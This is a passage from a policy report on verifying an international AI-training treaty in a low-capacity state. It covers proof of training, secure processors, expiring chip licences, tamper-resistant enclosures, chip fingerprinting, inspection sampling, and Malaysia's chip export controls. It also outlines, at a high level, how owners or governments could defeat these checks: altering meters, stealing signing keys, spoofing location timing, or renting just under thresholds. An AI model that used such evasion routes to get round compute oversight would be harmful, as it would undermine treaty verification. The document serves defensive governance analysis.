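Random sampling reduces how much computing the verifier has to repeat. If the week-long run consists of 1,000 such stretches and the owner has falsified 50, a verifier who repeats 60 stretches chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the false ones (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Those 60 stretches still amount to 6% of the original computing, enough to keep 100 H100s busy for 17 days. The owner also has to send its code and data to the machine that repeats the work, so Shavit suggests a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A low-capacity state is unlikely to have such a cluster, or the engineers to run it.

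Proof of training has advanced since Ansari placed it in the research stage. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built software that fingerprints the model and its data at every step and links the records in a signed chain, so that nobody can change one record without breaking the chain. It then repeats randomly chosen steps. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), it lengthened training by at most 19%, which would add up to about a day and a half to the week-long run in the example. Liu and Sharma want to make machine-learning research easier to trust, and their practical version assumes that trainers cannot forge or copy a disguised program running on their own computers. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing for a place on a leaderboard, but a government hiding a forbidden model would try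 much harder to forge or copy the program.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so it would keep the owner's secrets. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider such proofs impractical for the full training of a large language model. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

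Their own system lets a model's owner prove something easier, which is the score a finished model achieves on a test. The owner commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. This method might be useful for a treaty that limited what models can do, but it cannot show how much computing went into a model, which is what the Scher draft limits.

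These methods also work only on declared runs. Finding undeclared runs requires either the chip-hour accounting described above or monitoring devices outside the chip, such as those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

### A secure processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions. The design encloses each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small second computer, the guarantee processor, which checks that agreed rules are being followed. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, so it can detect which chips exchange data. A lone meter lacks this information, and without it, any one chip in a huge training run seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

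Petrie and Aarne explain how guarantee processors could count the operations behind a model spread over many chips:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor sets the count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to that data and how many operations each has performed.
3. The receiving processor merges this list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
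4. When results leave the system, the processor signs a certificate based on the list.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000. Adding up the separate entries gives the correct total of 3,000. The list needs about 30 bytes per chip, or 120 kilobytes for the 4,000 commercial chips, a tiny fraction of the data they exchange in training.

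The owner could still try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as if it were new data. To prevent this, either an auditor would vouch for incoming data or the system would delay it for months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, a run ten times over the limit would take at least 30 months. Vouching for data means sampling it and tracing where it came from, so this part would still need skilled people.

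The final certificate could reveal very little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a certificate stating only that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. Depending on the configuration, the owner alone or a group of states could set the rules, and the processor could refuse any change without enough of their signatures. The processor could also block the AI chip if the owner failed to install an update about every three months.

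Nobody has demonstrated the whole system on data-centre chips. The closest recent test of one component used a much smaller device. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) placed a hardware gate between an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator, so that the accelerator would run only jobs that a separate authority had approved. While the device ran a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones, adding about ten microseconds to each start. This is good evidence that hardware can enforce an approval with little delay, provided the owner cannot reset the gate or replace its key.

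It does not show how the authority would decide what to approve. One pass through El-Hadedy's small model took 210 jobs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a data-centre chip may carry out ten instructions of roughly this kind per second, so 4,000 chips would send the authority 40,000 requests a second. Only software could handle that many, and it would need rules for recognising forbidden training from individual pieces of arithmetic, which is the same difficulty that arises with a single meter.

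### Licences that run out

Offline licensing limits a chip without inspecting its work. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that allows a set amount of computing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the file contains the issuer's signature, which prevents forgeries, the chip's identity number, which stops the owner from using the licence on another chip, and a serial number, which stops the same chip from using it twice. A meter tracks how much of the allowance has been used, and the chip slows or stops when none is left. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so part of the idea has a commercial precedent.

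Ansari describes a proposal to cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. The week-long run would then take almost two years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stricter version, with thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip that each check for permission and can stop an essential function. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

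A licence does not restrict what a chip may compute, though, so the amount of computing it allows matters. If each of the 4,000 chips received a licence for a week's work, 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the licences would run out just as the forbidden run reached 10²⁴ FLOP. Daily licences would give the issuer seven chances to refuse before then, but the issuer would need a reason to refuse. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a licence only after auditors have received evidence of permitted use. Renewal would then depend on the chips' reports, and a government with weak courts would not have to seize any chips to stop a violation. It would, however, have to accept that the issuer can switch off computers on its territory.

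### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari's taxonomy puts proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches at the same research stage as on-chip metering, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. It lists workload classification as ready where data-centre operators cooperate. It ranks one scheme below all of these, as speculative, in which several governments must sign before a training run can start.

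The demonstrations since April 2026 justify slightly more hope about the software. Liu and Sharma have a small working system for certifying training, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier runs on readings that today's chips supply. The hardware has progressed less. No data-centre chip with a protected meter is on sale yet, and El-Hadedy's gate is on an embedded device and lets jobs through without measuring how much training they add up to.

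Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four already include on-chip verification, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include offline licensing. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the firms had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build FlexHEG into new chips and for those chips to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Countries that buy second-hand chips, or keep theirs for longer, would get the mechanisms later. Replacing the network cards in existing servers with secure ones could be faster.

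### Where the experts would have to be

A foreign or international verifier could do much of the routine work outside the member state, using automated servers to check attestations, add up meter readings and issue licences. The data-centre operators would have to switch the functions on and keep the firmware up to date. Commercial operators already employ people who do this kind of work, but the university with 24 chips might find it harder.

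Classification can also run remotely. When it flags a suspicious job, a verifier abroad can call the operator to ask about it. If the operator refuses to explain, someone in the country needs the legal power to require an explanation. That person could be a lawyer or an ordinary inspector and would not have to understand the classifier.

Proof of training is the most demanding. Petrie and Aarne expect manual audits of training logs to take a lot of skilled engineers' time, especially when developers use very different designs. The engineers could work in another country if the owner let the code and data leave. A state that kept the code and data at home would need its own experts and a trusted cluster, or a visiting team. Automated checks inside FlexHEG are meant to make this choice unnecessary, since the code and data would never leave the machine.

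Technicians would have to visit the imagined state's commercial data centres to fit FlexHEG to existing chips. They would open about 500 servers, install the new parts and seal them, probably with witnesses whom other members trust. A visiting team could do this once, whereas inspections need staff every year. Until the hardware exists, Scher and Thiergart's main substitute is greater physical access to data centres.

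## How far the readings can be trusted when the host holds the chip

After a team seals 500 servers and leaves, the chips stay for years in a building run by the people being inspected. The owner controls the power, the doors, the staff and usually the cameras, and can practise tampering with one chip before touching the rest. Electricity companies have a similar problem with the meters on their customers' premises, but chip owners are more likely to employ hardware engineers.

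Nvidia designed its chips' confidential computing mode to protect cloud customers who share machines, not to verify compliance by a host that holds the chip. Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that such features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that components used for verification would become much more of a target. Researchers have extracted secrets from commercial secure hardware to which they had physical access, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the record of hardware security features mixed at best.

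Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be secure enough, partly for commercial reasons. Tighter security can slow a chip down or delay its release. The experts often recommended a separate region of the chip used only for security, which Nvidia's AI chips lack.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance is how hard it is to alter a device or extract its secrets. Tamper evidence means that an attempt leaves visible traces, like a broken seal on a letter. Tamper response means that the device detects the attempt and reacts, usually by erasing its keys.

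The best-known tests for these properties come from FIPS 140, a standard for devices that store and use secret keys. The current version is *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by NIST, the US standards agency. Independent laboratories test each product, and the American and Canadian governments accept the results. The first three rows of the table follow a summary by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory. The last row follows a summary of the standard's previous version by Utimaco (2021), which sells such devices.

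| Level | Physical protection required | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None of the three |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows tampering | Evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; detection and response if someone opens a cover or door | Resistance and response |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole device; safeguards against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperature or voltage | Stronger resistance and response |

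Even a level 4 certificate would not be enough for a treaty to rely on a chip's readings. NIST's examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, not governments, and it warns that meeting the standard does not by itself make a device secure. It also makes the operator responsible for checking that the protection is sufficient. That works for a bank guarding its own keys, but under a treaty the operator is the party that might tamper with the chip.

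The tamper protection a chip needs depends on what the treaty uses it for. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for checking past use, as long as nobody could alter many devices unnoticed. Enforcing limits on future use, for example with a chip that stops working when its licence expires, also requires a response to tampering. Otherwise the owner could openly break the lock and keep computing.

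A low-capacity state has particular reason to want chips that disable themselves when tampered with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but warns that they must be backed by enforcement. A chip that disables itself provides part of that enforcement.

### Sealed enclosures

In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale had the top FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM model. None of the four is an AI chip. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and its enclosure has to release that heat while still blocking tools.

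A larger enclosure is easier to design because it does not have to fit one particular chip, but it is more likely to contain a chip that fails. Suppose 2% of chips fail each year. With eight chips in each sealed server, about 15% of servers would have a failed chip by the end of the year (1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15), or about 75 of the 500 in the imagined state. A trusted person would have to open and reseal each one. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that failed chips can be left inside, which would mean fewer visits but cost more.

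In the FlexHEG design, sensors would detect a breach of the enclosure and trigger erasure of the key that signs the chip's reports. The response could also disable the chip permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure with a mesh in its wall. The device derives the key from the mesh's electrical properties, so damage to the mesh would make the key unrecoverable. This design needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

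If a false alarm made a server destroy its eight chips, the owner would lose $240,000 at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume. The university would lose a third of its computing power. Erasing the keys would do less damage because the chips would still work, and an inspector could readmit them if the design allowed new keys.

Seals and round-the-clock cameras, which already help to monitor nuclear material, would be simpler to adapt. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. But they believe a determined government could probably defeat even the best enclosures available now, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

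Baker and colleagues see security advantages in separate monitoring devices, because designers can build them for security alone and fit them to existing chips. But precise monitoring might need one device for every AI chip, and the devices themselves would need tamper-evident enclosures and inspections.

### Replaceable keys

Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key by having the chip use its permanent key as little as possible. The chip uses the permanent key to sign a temporary one, then signs everyday reports with the temporary key. Petrie and Aarne describe commercial software that certifies training records this way. If the verifier required a new temporary key every week, a thief who had copied only the current one could forge reports for a week at most.

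A thief who copied the permanent key could keep approving new temporary keys. The verifier can stop accepting that chip's signatures, but only after discovering the theft. Rejecting them would also leave an honest owner with a chip that nobody could verify until someone replaced the key or the hardware.

Replacing a chip's keys can also change who approves its firmware. The manufacturer normally approves it, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the old keys and give that authority to a chosen verifier.

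Engineers can rarely repair a flaw in a chip's circuitry after manufacture. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the chips in the imagined state's two data centres would cost $120 million, and the treaty would have to specify who pays. A signature method can also become obsolete, and Ansari notes that if it is built into the hardware, the hardware has to be replaced too. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to use signatures that quantum computers cannot break.

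### Identifying a chip by its fingerprint

A physical fingerprint would identify a chip without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model that affect how fast their parts work. Tee and Happel used these differences to check that the right chip was answering a timed location test (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, workshop paper, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026).

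Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, round after round. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip and forms the fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which units compete and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, which rules out replayed answers. Someone would run the program on every chip before its sale and store the results. A trusted server would later have the chip repeat a run with one of the stored seeds.

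Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they stored eight runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of the two runs, they identified every chip correctly.

Twenty-four chips is a small sample, however. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5%. At that rate, 60 of the 4,000 commercial chips would fail each round of checks even if all were genuine. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart will take more runs, and they have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use. A verifier usually knows which chip should be responding, though, and comparing a chip with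 its own record should be easier than picking it out of thousands.

Combining the fingerprint with a location check is harder. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier must subtract from the reply time. To keep the location error within 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the run time to within a millisecond, or 0.03%. An owner who finished the run 1% early would gain 29 milliseconds, enough at fibre speed to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip fast enough, and that testing this will take several rounds of attempted attacks.

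The preparation is also slow. Using a fresh seed every day for five years requires 1,825 seeds, and running each one eight times would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours before it is sold. Chips already in data centres have no record of these runs, so a trusted party would have to make one on site.

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only which chip had responded, not whether the owner had altered its meter. A related method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic to identify the chip's model, but it cannot identify the individual chip.

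### A smuggler, a tenant and a government

A smuggler wants to make money from the chip, so an attack that costs more than the chip is not worthwhile. NIST also describes the aim of good security as making attacks cost more than they are worth. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and a properly enforced check at start-up can in principle deal with commercial cheats, who mostly look for software flaws. H100s already have both in some form. But an attack that exploits a software flaw in one chip may work on thousands, which would reduce the cost per chip to almost nothing.

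Smugglers often don't need to tamper with the chip. Tech Policy Press objects that owners can disable location pings fairly easily, though an expiring licence would discourage this.

A foreign cloud company that runs the imagined state's two data centres is a more serious opponent, because it has its own engineers and years of undisturbed access to the chips. Ansari expects well-resourced private groups in permissive countries to attack selected chips physically, though not on an industrial scale. At the speeds assumed earlier, 200 altered chips would complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 145 days, while ten would need almost eight years. Enclosures that show tampering or respond to it would probably stop the company, as long as someone from outside inspects them.

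The host government would struggle to check for tampering itself. Its officials could count servers, compare serial numbers and check seals against photographs, but they probably could not tell a genuine circuit board from a carefully altered one. The company would also control the cameras and the visitor log, and employ the engineers who understand the equipment. Petrie and Aarne think that software checks backed by today's chips may suffice for domestic regulation, where a major effort to attack them could be difficult to hide. Such an effort would be much easier to hide in a country with no regulator looking for it.

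A remote verifier might be the first to notice tampering, if chips stopped reporting or their usage readings did not match the building's power consumption. The government's own best chance of finding out is probably a technician who reports it, because altering 200 chips would be hard for one person to do, and officials can protect a whistleblower without understanding the engineering.

Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report to decide who is to blame for a violation. A host government can reasonably be expected to detect a violation on its territory before an international verifier does, so a failure to report it could indicate complicity. That inference is unsafe for a low-capacity state, because its officials may not have known about the violation. It would be fairer to ask whether the government let inspectors in promptly once someone else reported a suspected violation.

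A government that cheats can do things a company can't, such as holding up inspectors at the airport, ordering the operator to cooperate and threatening anyone who might talk. Ansari still considers it implausible that even a highly capable state would attack thousands of chips one by one. Ansari sees a greater danger in a flaw planted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. A low-capacity state that imports its chips would struggle to plant such a flaw, but a chip-producing ally could do it for that state.

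Ansari therefore asks that attacks by governments leave traces inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than asking for perfect resistance to them. The host's own officials cannot do these inspections when the host is the suspect, so a treaty that guards against cheating by governments needs outside inspectors.

### How many chips to examine

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing. They have to examine the chips and monitoring equipment instead. Baker and colleagues conclude that random inspections are necessary unless the chips' security features are tamper-proof as well as tamper-evident.

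*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how such a visit could work. The inspectors choose chips at random from a list of identifiers, and the operator gives them access to check each one for tampering. They arrive at short notice and at unpredictable times, and cameras can watch for tampering between visits.

Suppose they examine 60 of the 4,000 commercial chips. If the owner has altered 200, or 5%, each chip they pick has a 95% chance of being untouched. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is then

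1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

If the owner has altered only ten, each of those has a 98.5% chance of escaping the sample, and the inspectors' chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14, or about 14%.

To raise this to 95% in one visit, they would have to examine about 1,035 chips, more than a quarter of the total.

Ten altered chips are less of a threat to the ban itself, because they would need eight years to break it. Inspectors who came every three months and checked a new sample of 60 chips each time would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten within five years. The Scher draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is harder to protect, since ten chips would cross it in 29 days.

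These figures assume that the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, their chance of exposing the 200-chip scheme in one visit would fall from 95% to 78%. The inspectors also have to spread their sample across many servers. An inspector in a hurry might open eight servers and examine all 64 chips inside. If the 200 altered chips filled 25 servers, that inspector would have only about a 34% chance of opening any of those servers.

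### Who could send the inspectors

The imagined state would need a few visits a year from people trained in electronics, but it would not have to employ them. A treaty organisation, such as the Coalition Technical Body in the Scher draft, could send one team to several small countries in turn. Another arrangement could follow FIPS 140, under which accredited private laboratories do the testing and more than one government accepts their results. These laboratories already have many of the right skills, but manufacturers choose which laboratory tests their products, and a treaty could hardly let a data centre's owner choose its inspector.

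Other members could also send inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones, because the United States and China, for example, would each want to check on the other for their own reasons. The same motive might bring American inspectors to a data centre that a Chinese company runs in a third country. That motive would be weaker at a site that neither power worries about, such as the university, so a treaty body would have to cover those sites.

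The host has to admit the inspectors, whoever sends them, and give them the legal right to open the servers. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected side accompany inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI. The imagined state could provide an official for each visit, but the cloud company would want its own engineer there too, because an official who didn't know the equipment could not tell whether the inspectors were checking the servers or stealing from them.

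## Which state duties the hardware replaces and which it leaves

Escorting inspectors is a small part of the imagined state's duties to other members. It would also have to find its chips, keep records of them, watch its borders, know who rents computing power and act when someone breaks the rules. The table shows what each duty in the Scher draft involves with ordinary chips and then with self-reporting chips. The third column is optimistic because it assumes that location checks, protected usage meters, sealed enclosures and expiring licences all work, when only location checks are close to ready.

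| Duty | With ordinary chips | With verifying chips | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare facilities | Officials search for every cluster above 16 H100s | Chips that check in reveal themselves; officials still search for the rest | Reduced for new chips, unchanged for old ones |
| Keep a chip registry | Officials collect 4,024 entries and update them every 90 days | The manufacturer and an international body hold the entries; owners report changes | Mostly moved |
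| Track imports and transfers | Customs officers check papers and cargo | Location checks show a move abroad once the chip is running; customs still checks cargo | Reduced |
| Admit inspectors | Foreign inspectors stay at the declared sites | Foreign teams visit a few times a year | Reduced |
| Identify cloud customers | Operators check customers and officials check operators | The same | Unchanged |
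| Report | Owners and officials prepare notices of training runs, with code, data and FLOP estimates | Chips report the FLOP; owners still give notice and hand over code and data; officials still answer other members' questions | Partly moved |
| Act on violations | Regulators, police and courts stop and punish them | An expiring licence can stop the chips; punishment stays with the state | Partly moved |

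The hardware does not eliminate any of these duties. It comes closest to eliminating routine visits to confirm that a chip is still in its rack, but somebody still has to run the landmark servers and read the results.

Scher and colleagues expect better on-chip mechanisms to allow fewer inspections, but the inspectors who would stay at declared sites work for the coalition, so the first saving is in the coalition's budget. The host state would provide fewer escorts and face less disruption. Its own officials spend their time on searches, record-keeping, customs work and enforcement, and the chips help much more with record-keeping than with the rest.

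### A location reading needs a record

Suppose one of the university's chips replies to a landmark quickly enough to show that it is within 100 km of Kigali. If the registry lists it at the university, its location matches the record. If the registry lists it in Nairobi, someone may have moved it without approval, sold it properly but forgotten to report the sale, or typed the wrong serial number. The reply time can't show which of these happened, because it would be the same in each case.

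A missing response from a chip is harder to interpret. Suppose 4,016 of the country's 4,024 chips respond this month and eight do not, then a month later the eight respond from a neighbouring country. Under the Scher draft, this is a lawful transfer if the owner had approval and a violation otherwise. Only a record of the transfer can show which it was. This is probably why registries are so common in treaty proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six also track chips from production.

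The state does not have to create this record itself. A manufacturer that signs each chip's public key at the factory can keep a list of every genuine chip it has made. An international body could combine that list with the location readings to produce an approximate entry for each chip. The Scher draft would allow this arrangement.

However, chip makers sell many of their chips to server manufacturers and distributors, so a chip maker's sales records may name a company two or three sales away from the data centre. A location reading identifies the chip's region but not its building. Whoever installs the chip would therefore need to register it, and expiring licences could give them a reason to. If an unregistered chip ran at 1% of its speed, its owner would register it without an official having to find them first.

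Keeping the entries correct afterwards is more work than creating them:

- **Resale.** Nothing in a chip changes when its owner does. If the buyer leaves it in the same rack, its location and firmware stay the same too. The buyer and seller would both have to report the sale, and the issuer could refuse to renew the licence until they had. But the buyer may be a shell company, and finding out who owns it takes a company register and an official who can demand documents.
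- **Repair.** At the 2% annual failure rate assumed earlier, about 80 of the 4,000 commercial chips would fail each year. A repairer might send back a different chip with a different key, so the repairer is the best person to update the entry. That means treating repairers as part of the verification system and checking them from time to time.
- **Scrapping.** A scrapped chip and a hidden one are equally silent. The Scher draft counts a broken chip as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so someone trustworthy has to see it destroyed. Two data centres could keep 80 dead chips in a locked room until the next inspection.

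An international database could replace most of a national one. The state would still have to name a legally responsible person for each site and settle disputes in which two companies claim the same chips or both deny owning them. Ministries that register companies and land already do similar work, and neither task requires expertise in chips.

### Malaysia's missing list

Malaysia has been building this kind of capacity since 2025 to support American export controls, not a treaty. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Anyone who knows or suspects that chips may be put to a restricted use must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand.

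According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, the exporter compares the product with a list of technical specifications and, if there is a risk of restricted use, submits an assessment form. An office in the trade ministry replies by email on whether the shipment needs a permit. The directive is broader than the announcement because it applies to advanced AI chips from any country. The government notified the scheme to the World Trade Organization as non-automatic licensing, which means that approval is not a formality (*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

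Malaysia based the rule on its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which was already 15 years old when AI chips became a concern. A country without such a law would need to pass one before it could adopt a similar rule.

Customs officers have since made two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, listed in the paperwork as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they intercepted another 30, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials suspect one syndicate of five smuggling attempts, including these two. The servers were being shipped as cargo, so no location check would have found them, and officers had to inspect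 the shipments.

However, the permit rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, and it created no record of the chips that arrive and stay. On 1 December 2026, more than 16 months after the rule began, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that the minister had asked the United States to name the importers so that Malaysia could list them in its own registry and watch for later shipments abroad.

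Washington may not have a full list either. Since 19 November 2026, however, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but that exporters must report them. From the licences and reports, American officials should soon learn where most new chips are supposed to go, but they will learn much less about the chips already in Malaysian data centres.

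Chips with built-in verification would have helped considerably here. A firmware update and a few well-placed landmarks could have produced a list of the participating Nvidia chips running in Malaysia, and Nvidia could have matched many of them to their first buyers. If whoever ran the system had shared the results, Malaysian officials would have started with a nearly complete list and a few hundred questions.

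It's less clear that a shortage of officials explains the missing records. Data centres are a large business in Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that on the day the trade minister asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not accept conditions that kept out Chinese investors. A government in that position may have enough staff to ask who owns the chips but not be eager to do so. Better hardware would make the chips easier to count, but it would not make the government more willing to count them.

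### Customers a chip cannot identify

A location check does not reveal who is using the chips. Speedmatrix, the firm at the centre of the Malaysian dispute, is a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, location pings would have confirmed that the chips were in Johor without showing that they were being used for Alibaba.

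The United States tried to close this route with the same rule of 19 November. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using chips remotely in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping them. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also covers data centres that provide such power to companies whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places.

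"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The imagined state's commercial data centres have more than five times that many. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for local customers and then starts renting 800 of them to a Chinese company comes under it, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

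None of this relies on the chip, which cannot detect who signed the rental contract or who owns the signing company's parent. Exporters and data-centre operators have to do the work by reading contracts and company records. An earlier American rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, likewise requires the recipient to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

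This could help a low-capacity state, because operators on its territory may already be checking their customers to satisfy the American government. But the American rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, while enforcing a treaty on training requires knowing what the customer is doing. A Brazilian or French company could rent all 4,000 chips without triggering the remote-access test. Even a Chinese company could stay just below the threshold by renting 750 H100s, and could pass the Scher draft's prohibition line in about 39 days at the speeds assumed for the week-long run.

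The two kinds of evidence work best together. A usage report could show that 750 chips spent a month on the same job, and the operator's contract would show whose job it was. The treaty could require operators to keep these contracts and give them to the verifier on request. The state's remaining duty would be to deal with operators that refuse.

### Chips that never report

A state joining the treaty would start with the chips it already has. H100s could probably take part in location checks after a firmware update, but they have no protected usage meter. Some older or less common chips may not even have the secure key that a location check needs. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about controlling chips in monitored facilities, but only if the treaty is limited to specialised AI chips and excludes older and general-purpose ones that lack built-in security. Monitoring devices outside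 the chip might cover some of the excluded chips, but whether they can cover all of them is an open question.

The imagined state could move its old chips to a site with inspectors, fit external monitors, or have the chips switched off, with someone checking that they stay off. The Scher draft prescribes the last option when no other method gives enough assurance. Replacing the university's 24 chips would cost $720,000 at $30,000 each. For a treaty body, that could be cheaper than years of visits to one basement, but it would give the university faster chips under an agreement meant to limit AI.

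Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. A July 2026 analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributable to China as a whole, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would make 250 clusters the size of the imagined state's commercial stock.

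Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular data centres, though it was looking for just the largest sites.

Finding the rest from outside gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, it can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Electricity records don't help much, because the container draws about as much power as many mid-sized businesses. These limits assume that owners are not trying to hide their facilities. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

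Chips with built-in verification make this search smaller over time, but not at the start. If every new chip needs a licence to run at full speed and the licence depends on checking in, an owner gains little by hiding one, so the undeclared stock stops growing and slowly wears out. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if all new chips are tracked to monitored sites, the search for hidden ones is needed only when the agreement begins. But the chips hidden on that day lack the new features, so the hardware would not help the imagined state's police and customs officers when they had the most searching to do. Outside help would be more useful, and a one-off search suits a visiting team better than a permanent duty does. Under the Scher draft, intelligence agencies and domestic police forces across the coalition are already expected to search together.

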